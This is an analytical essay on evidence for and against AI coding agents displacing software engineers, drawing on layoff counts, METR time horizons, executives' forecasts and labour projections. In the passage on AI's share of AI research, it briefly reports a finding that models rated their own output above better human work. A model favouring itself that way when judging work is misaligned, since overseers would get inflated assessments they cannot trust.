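Much of the disagreement arises because companies are addressing different audiences. Telling investors that AI made the cuts possible makes a chief executive sound forward-looking rather than careless for having over-hired. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they stress AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than financial trouble. Companies that sell AI have a further reason to say that it works. These incentives don't apply to a form for New York's labour department, where ticking the box wins no investors and may bring awkward questions from the press, the state and the remaining staff, as Meta's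 revolt suggests. So as measures of jobs that AI took over, Challenger's 21% is probably too high and New York's 0.2% too low.

The executives were answering a survey, so they had less reason to flatter investors or staff. Besides the 21% who had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor read the gap between 21% and 2% as a sign that executives, like everyone else, fall for misleading stories about AI. An analyst at the research firm Forrester supports this reading, saying nine in ten companies preparing such layoffs have no tested AI system ready to take over the work. But the survey dates from around the start of 2026, and models have improved a lot since. Some of those executives may have been right about AI but acted early, and the survey doesn't show which ones were simply wrong.

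The announced totals also vary too much from month to month to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers linked 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements move the total. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, said in November that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, partly because of AI. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 15,790 cuts in Ohio that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so this one plan probably explains much of November's jump. The plan will take years to carry out, and it affects people who make and ship household goods rather than software engineers.

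Technology firms announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, while cuts in the whole economy fell by 41%. But these totals include salespeople, recruiters and managers, and don't account for hiring by the same firms.

The counts leave out jobs that companies never filled. Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs averages about 5,000 a month. Using a model, its economists estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June in the industries it affects. If that estimate is roughly right, then even if all the companies that blame layoffs on AI are telling the truth, those layoffs account for at most half of AI's effect on jobs.

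### Why hiring falls before layoffs rise

Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, about 100 of whom leave each year. If agents save a tenth of the work and the company wants no more software, it can stop recruiting for a year and reach 900 engineers without dismissing anyone. If it dismissed 100 people instead, it would have to pay them severance. Block gave the employees it laid off 20 weeks' pay, another week for each year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000. For a developer on the US median wage, the 20 weeks' pay and the $5,000 alone come to about $57,000, or $5.7 million for 100 people.

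Dismissals also remove knowledge the company needs to use agents well. Engineers who know why the payroll program treats one warehouse differently can spot an agent's mistake, and Meta's teams had problems after losing such people. A hiring freeze is also easier to undo. A company that overrates agents and stops recruiting can start again later, while one that has dismissed its engineers must find new ones and teach them the system.

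This is why Narayanan and Kapoor call layoffs the wrong signal of AI's benefits. Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot slowed hiring fits their view. Goldman Sachs said in August that AI's drag on hiring was clearly visible in employment data but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers (Wilkins, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, 2026). That is compatible with what Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director, which is that the data show no mass replacement of workers (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

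The argument also works against Narayanan and Kapoor. If displacement starts with hiring, debunking claims of AI layoffs can't show that there is little displacement; it is evidence only against fast displacement. The company in the example loses a tenth of its engineers each year, so it would need about five years without hiring to shrink by 40%. If agents could suddenly do 40% of its work, and a rival cut its prices to match, the company couldn't wait that long and would have to dismiss people. The shortage of convincing layoff cases is therefore good evidence that agents hadn't suddenly made large numbers of engineers redundant by late 2026.

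### Companies where AI writes nearly all the code

If writing code were most of a software engineer's job, the effect of AI coding agents on jobs should be clearest at the companies that build them. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

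The 45-fold rise at Anthropic measures code, so it doesn't show that two engineers can now do the work of 90. At Meta, the number of features grew far more slowly than the number of code changes. Agents also write some code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as tools for a single experiment. The rise shows that Anthropic's engineers hardly write code by hand any more, but it can't be used to work out how many of them the company could do without.

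The number of engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI can't show this either, because both companies are growing so quickly. Suppose an AI company's software work grows tenfold in two years while agents make each engineer five times as productive. The company doubles its engineering staff and advertises many vacancies. Without agents it would have needed ten times its original staff, so agents are doing the work of four fifths of the engineers it would otherwise need. Outsiders see only the hiring, which looks like proof that AI creates engineering jobs.

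These companies are unusual in other ways too. Their engineers know the agents better than other engineers do, and can use new models before customers get them. Much of their code is recent, so they have few twenty-year-old systems that only one person understands. This should make agents more useful to them than to a typical bank. But a slightly better model can be worth billions of dollars to an AI company, so it can afford to keep adding engineers long after a payroll firm would have stopped. These companies also sell coding agents, and a high share of AI-written code helps them advertise those agents.

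If the number of engineers fell at a company growing this fast, that would be strong evidence of displacement, because almost everything else is pushing the number up, but we can conclude little about engineers elsewhere if it rises. A payroll provider with steady sales and agents that write nearly all its code would be a much better test, because it would have no sales growth to keep its engineers busy.

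## Forecasts of replacement and how they have fared

The people who build coding agents have made some of the boldest predictions about software engineers. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That May he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. At Davos in January 2026 he said models might be six to twelve months away from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish.

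In February, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, predicted that by the end of the year everyone would be a product manager, everyone would code, and "the title software engineer is going to start to go away" (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). He also expected many other companies to have Claude write all their code by then.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
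|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed across the industry |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed across the industry |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open, with no losses on that scale |
| Amodei: AI may do most or all of an engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | First date missed, second unlikely |
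| Cherny: many companies have Claude write all their code | End of 2026 | Probably too early |
| Cherny: the job title starts to go away | End of 2026 | Little sign of it |

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. AI was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026, but web developers surveyed this year put their own average at 56%. Epoch AI's November test is the strongest evidence against the end-to-end forecast. No model met the test's standard for an employee on any task, though much of the work was research.

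Only two of the six forecasts are about jobs. Cherny's is about a job title, and a firm can rename its engineers "builders" without cutting any jobs. Cherny made the forecast on Rachitsky's podcast, and Rachitsky's figures in November showed engineering openings at technology companies still growing slightly. Product managers had gained on engineers in hiring, and that part of the forecast has held up best. Cherny also warned that the change would be painful for a lot of people, and the fall in junior hiring fits that warning better than it fits the forecast about titles.

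### Why specification and review might follow coding

Cherny's account of his own job sounds a lot like the normal-technology view. In February he said he hadn't edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked the code, and he spent his time talking to users and working out what to build. He differs from Narayanan and Kapoor about how long this will last. He said engineers still have to understand the underlying principles, but that this won't matter in a year or two. Amodei had given the reasoning in March 2025. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions, and AI would make them more productive for as long as they did. But he said AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

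This is a better argument than simply predicting that models will improve, because the boundary between deciding and executing depends on the size of the task the agent is given. An engineer who asks an agent to add a 25% supplement for hours after 10 p.m. has already decided what the program should do. If the payroll manager instead asks an agent to make the program comply with the new union agreement, the agent has to read the agreement, list the cases it leaves open, ask the manager about them, write the code, and rerun February's payroll to see whose pay changes. The task now includes most of the specification and much of the testing. The manager still answers the questions that need authority, but no engineer is involved.

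Matt Welsh, a former computer science professor at Harvard, made a more radical case in *The End of Programming*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2023. He expected trained AI systems to replace most hand-written software, leaving people mainly to choose training examples and evaluate results. There would then be little code left to review. Such a replacement seems least likely for software such as payroll, where the same inputs must give the same wages every month and an auditor must be able to trace how they were calculated. So far, agents have mostly written ordinary code, greatly increasing the amount produced.

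### How long a task agents can finish

The main evidence that agents are taking on bigger tasks comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The model itself usually spends much less time on the task.

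OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

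Half of the time isn't good enough for payroll. A simple version of METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. With *h* at 40 hours and *k* at 0.8 (a value chosen for illustration), an agent completes a one-day task 78% of the time, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes. That looks like a lot of protection for reviewers. But if *k* stays the same, the eight minutes double as often as the 40 hours do. Six doublings turn eight minutes into a full working day, and at one doubling every four months that takes two years.

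The 99% figure is unknown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring it would take many more tasks, though METR expects a similar trend. The length of the longest tasks is also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months, so the exact level matters little to anyone who trusts the trend.

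It is much less clear whether the trend carries over to an engineer's job. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew it would need less time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also cleaner than real work, because someone has already decided what needs to be done, the instructions leave little out, and a computer can score the result.

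### Benchmarks and real requests

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the two companies. He uses the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate of a METR-style horizon for the same models is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, his estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure; OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes.

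The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing. If they did, a gap that size would seriously undermine the displacement argument. One objection Naam records is that some real requests are impossible, while benchmark designers remove such tasks. If 15% of requests can't succeed whoever attempts them, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if the share is above 20%, no 80% horizon exists.

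Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the current pace real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months, which would delay replacement but do little to prevent it. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, benchmark trends will become less and less useful for predicting when agents can do an engineer's job, but four months at one company is very little data for such a conclusion.

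METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Designing a useful test is close to the "deciding" layer of software work, so this is good evidence that longer time horizons haven't yet come with the ability to do that work. But one round of results can't show how fast models are improving at these tasks, and agents were hopeless at day-long coding tasks not long ago.

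### AI's share of AI research

AI research provides a test of the argument in a field where the decisions are hard and most of the work is software. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If "led" means what it appears to, agents have begun to take over decisions as well as execution. But people supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That is a weakness because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

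OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a more modest role for AI. The company says it has built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

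The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using an index of benchmark scores, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, and if the 1.9 estimate is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

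Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless sees no clear bottleneck to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, and argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away.

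The same figures can support the opposite view. Anthropic's engineers each contribute over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. The two numbers cover different periods and shouldn't be expected to match, but the gap between them resembles the gap between lines of code and releases on GitHub. Something other than writing code is limiting progress, even at a company that can spend heavily to remove the limit. Part of the limit is surely computing power, and a shortage of that doesn't protect engineers' jobs.

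### Forecasters expected too little

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
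| Longest task that agents complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | None that is large by now (most forecasters) | None that is large |

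Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI reports that in a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%, but the median forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted for six months' time would take six to eighteen months. If Amodei's Davos forecast slips by the same factor of up to three, AI would do most or all of an engineer's work by January 2029 at the latest. The rule comes from 18 months of forecasts, mostly about benchmarks and revenue, so it may not hold for whole jobs. But it is a reason to treat a missed deadline as weak evidence that the event won't happen.

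The last row of the table is the most relevant to jobs. The people who underestimated AI's capability were right that employment would hold up. By Todd's estimate, AI progress on FrontierMath came more than three years earlier than forecast, but no wave of job losses came with it. So people can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its effect on employment.

This is less reassuring for engineers than it seems. Revenue and the share of work tasks AI helps with both measure how much people use AI, and forecasters underestimated those too, which fits poorly with a view that expects slow diffusion. The lack of a large effect on the whole economy was also nearly guaranteed. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks and saves a third of the time on each, it saves under 2% of all labour, which would be hard to see in national employment even if employers cut an hour of work for every hour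 saved. Software is much further along in adopting AI, and employment of coders has grown more slowly, though AI may not be the cause.

### The official projection for 2035

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that software developer jobs will grow 10% by 2035, an increase of roughly 170,000. The Bureau first projects the size of the labour force and economy, then estimates what each industry will produce and how many workers it will need. Finally, it estimates each occupation's share of those workers, adjusting for changes such as new technology. Because the method assumes close to full employment in the final year, it can't forecast mass unemployment, but it can project a decline in a particular occupation, as it does for programmers.

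The Bureau's record for software is instructive. Its handbooks give these figures for the projection it made from 2008 to 2018 (developers were then called software engineers):

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected for 2018 | Actual in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 910,000 | 1,205,000 | 1,366,000 |
| Computer programmers | 427,000 | 414,000 | 250,000 |
| Both | 1,336,000 | 1,619,000 | 1,616,000 |

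The forecast for the total was almost exactly right, partly by luck, because two large errors cancelled out. The Bureau expected the number of programmers to fall by 3%, and it fell by 41%. Some of that drop came from people getting a developer's title for similar work, but this kind of error is still a concern now. If agents split today's developers into people who decide what to build and people who mostly write code to order, the Bureau could again be right about the total and badly wrong about the second group.

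A method built on past relationships between industries and occupations is also slow to reflect change when those relationships stop holding. Nothing between 2008 and 2018 resembled an agent that completes a week's work. The projection is a sensible estimate of what happens if AI changes software about as gradually as earlier tools did, but whether it will is disputed.

### The normal-technology view in November 2026

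In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues restate the normal-technology view and announce a new research organisation, STABL. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They want to take both seriously. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed and insist that technology fit around them.

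They concede that advanced AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it regularly. They had called AI transformative before, but the rest is at least a change of emphasis. "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argued against picturing AI as a potentially superintelligent entity, while the new research agenda includes looking for early warnings that AI is automating its own development.

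Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they see AI falling further behind on open-ended work than on work that is easy to verify. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. METR's judgement tasks and Naam's comparison also suggest a gap between the two kinds of work, though only Naam's comparison offers any evidence that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models, which will let critics check their expectations against new results. If reviewers begin to accept agents' papers, one of the main supports for the normal-technology view will weaken.

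The June essay on software engineers uses bottlenecks mostly to explain why people keep their jobs, while the November restatement treats finding a bottleneck as only the "starting point" of analysis. Its example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the testing faster. By the same reasoning, software firms would look for ways to specify, check and approve agents' work with less human time, and each success would remove some of the work that the June essay expects engineers to keep.
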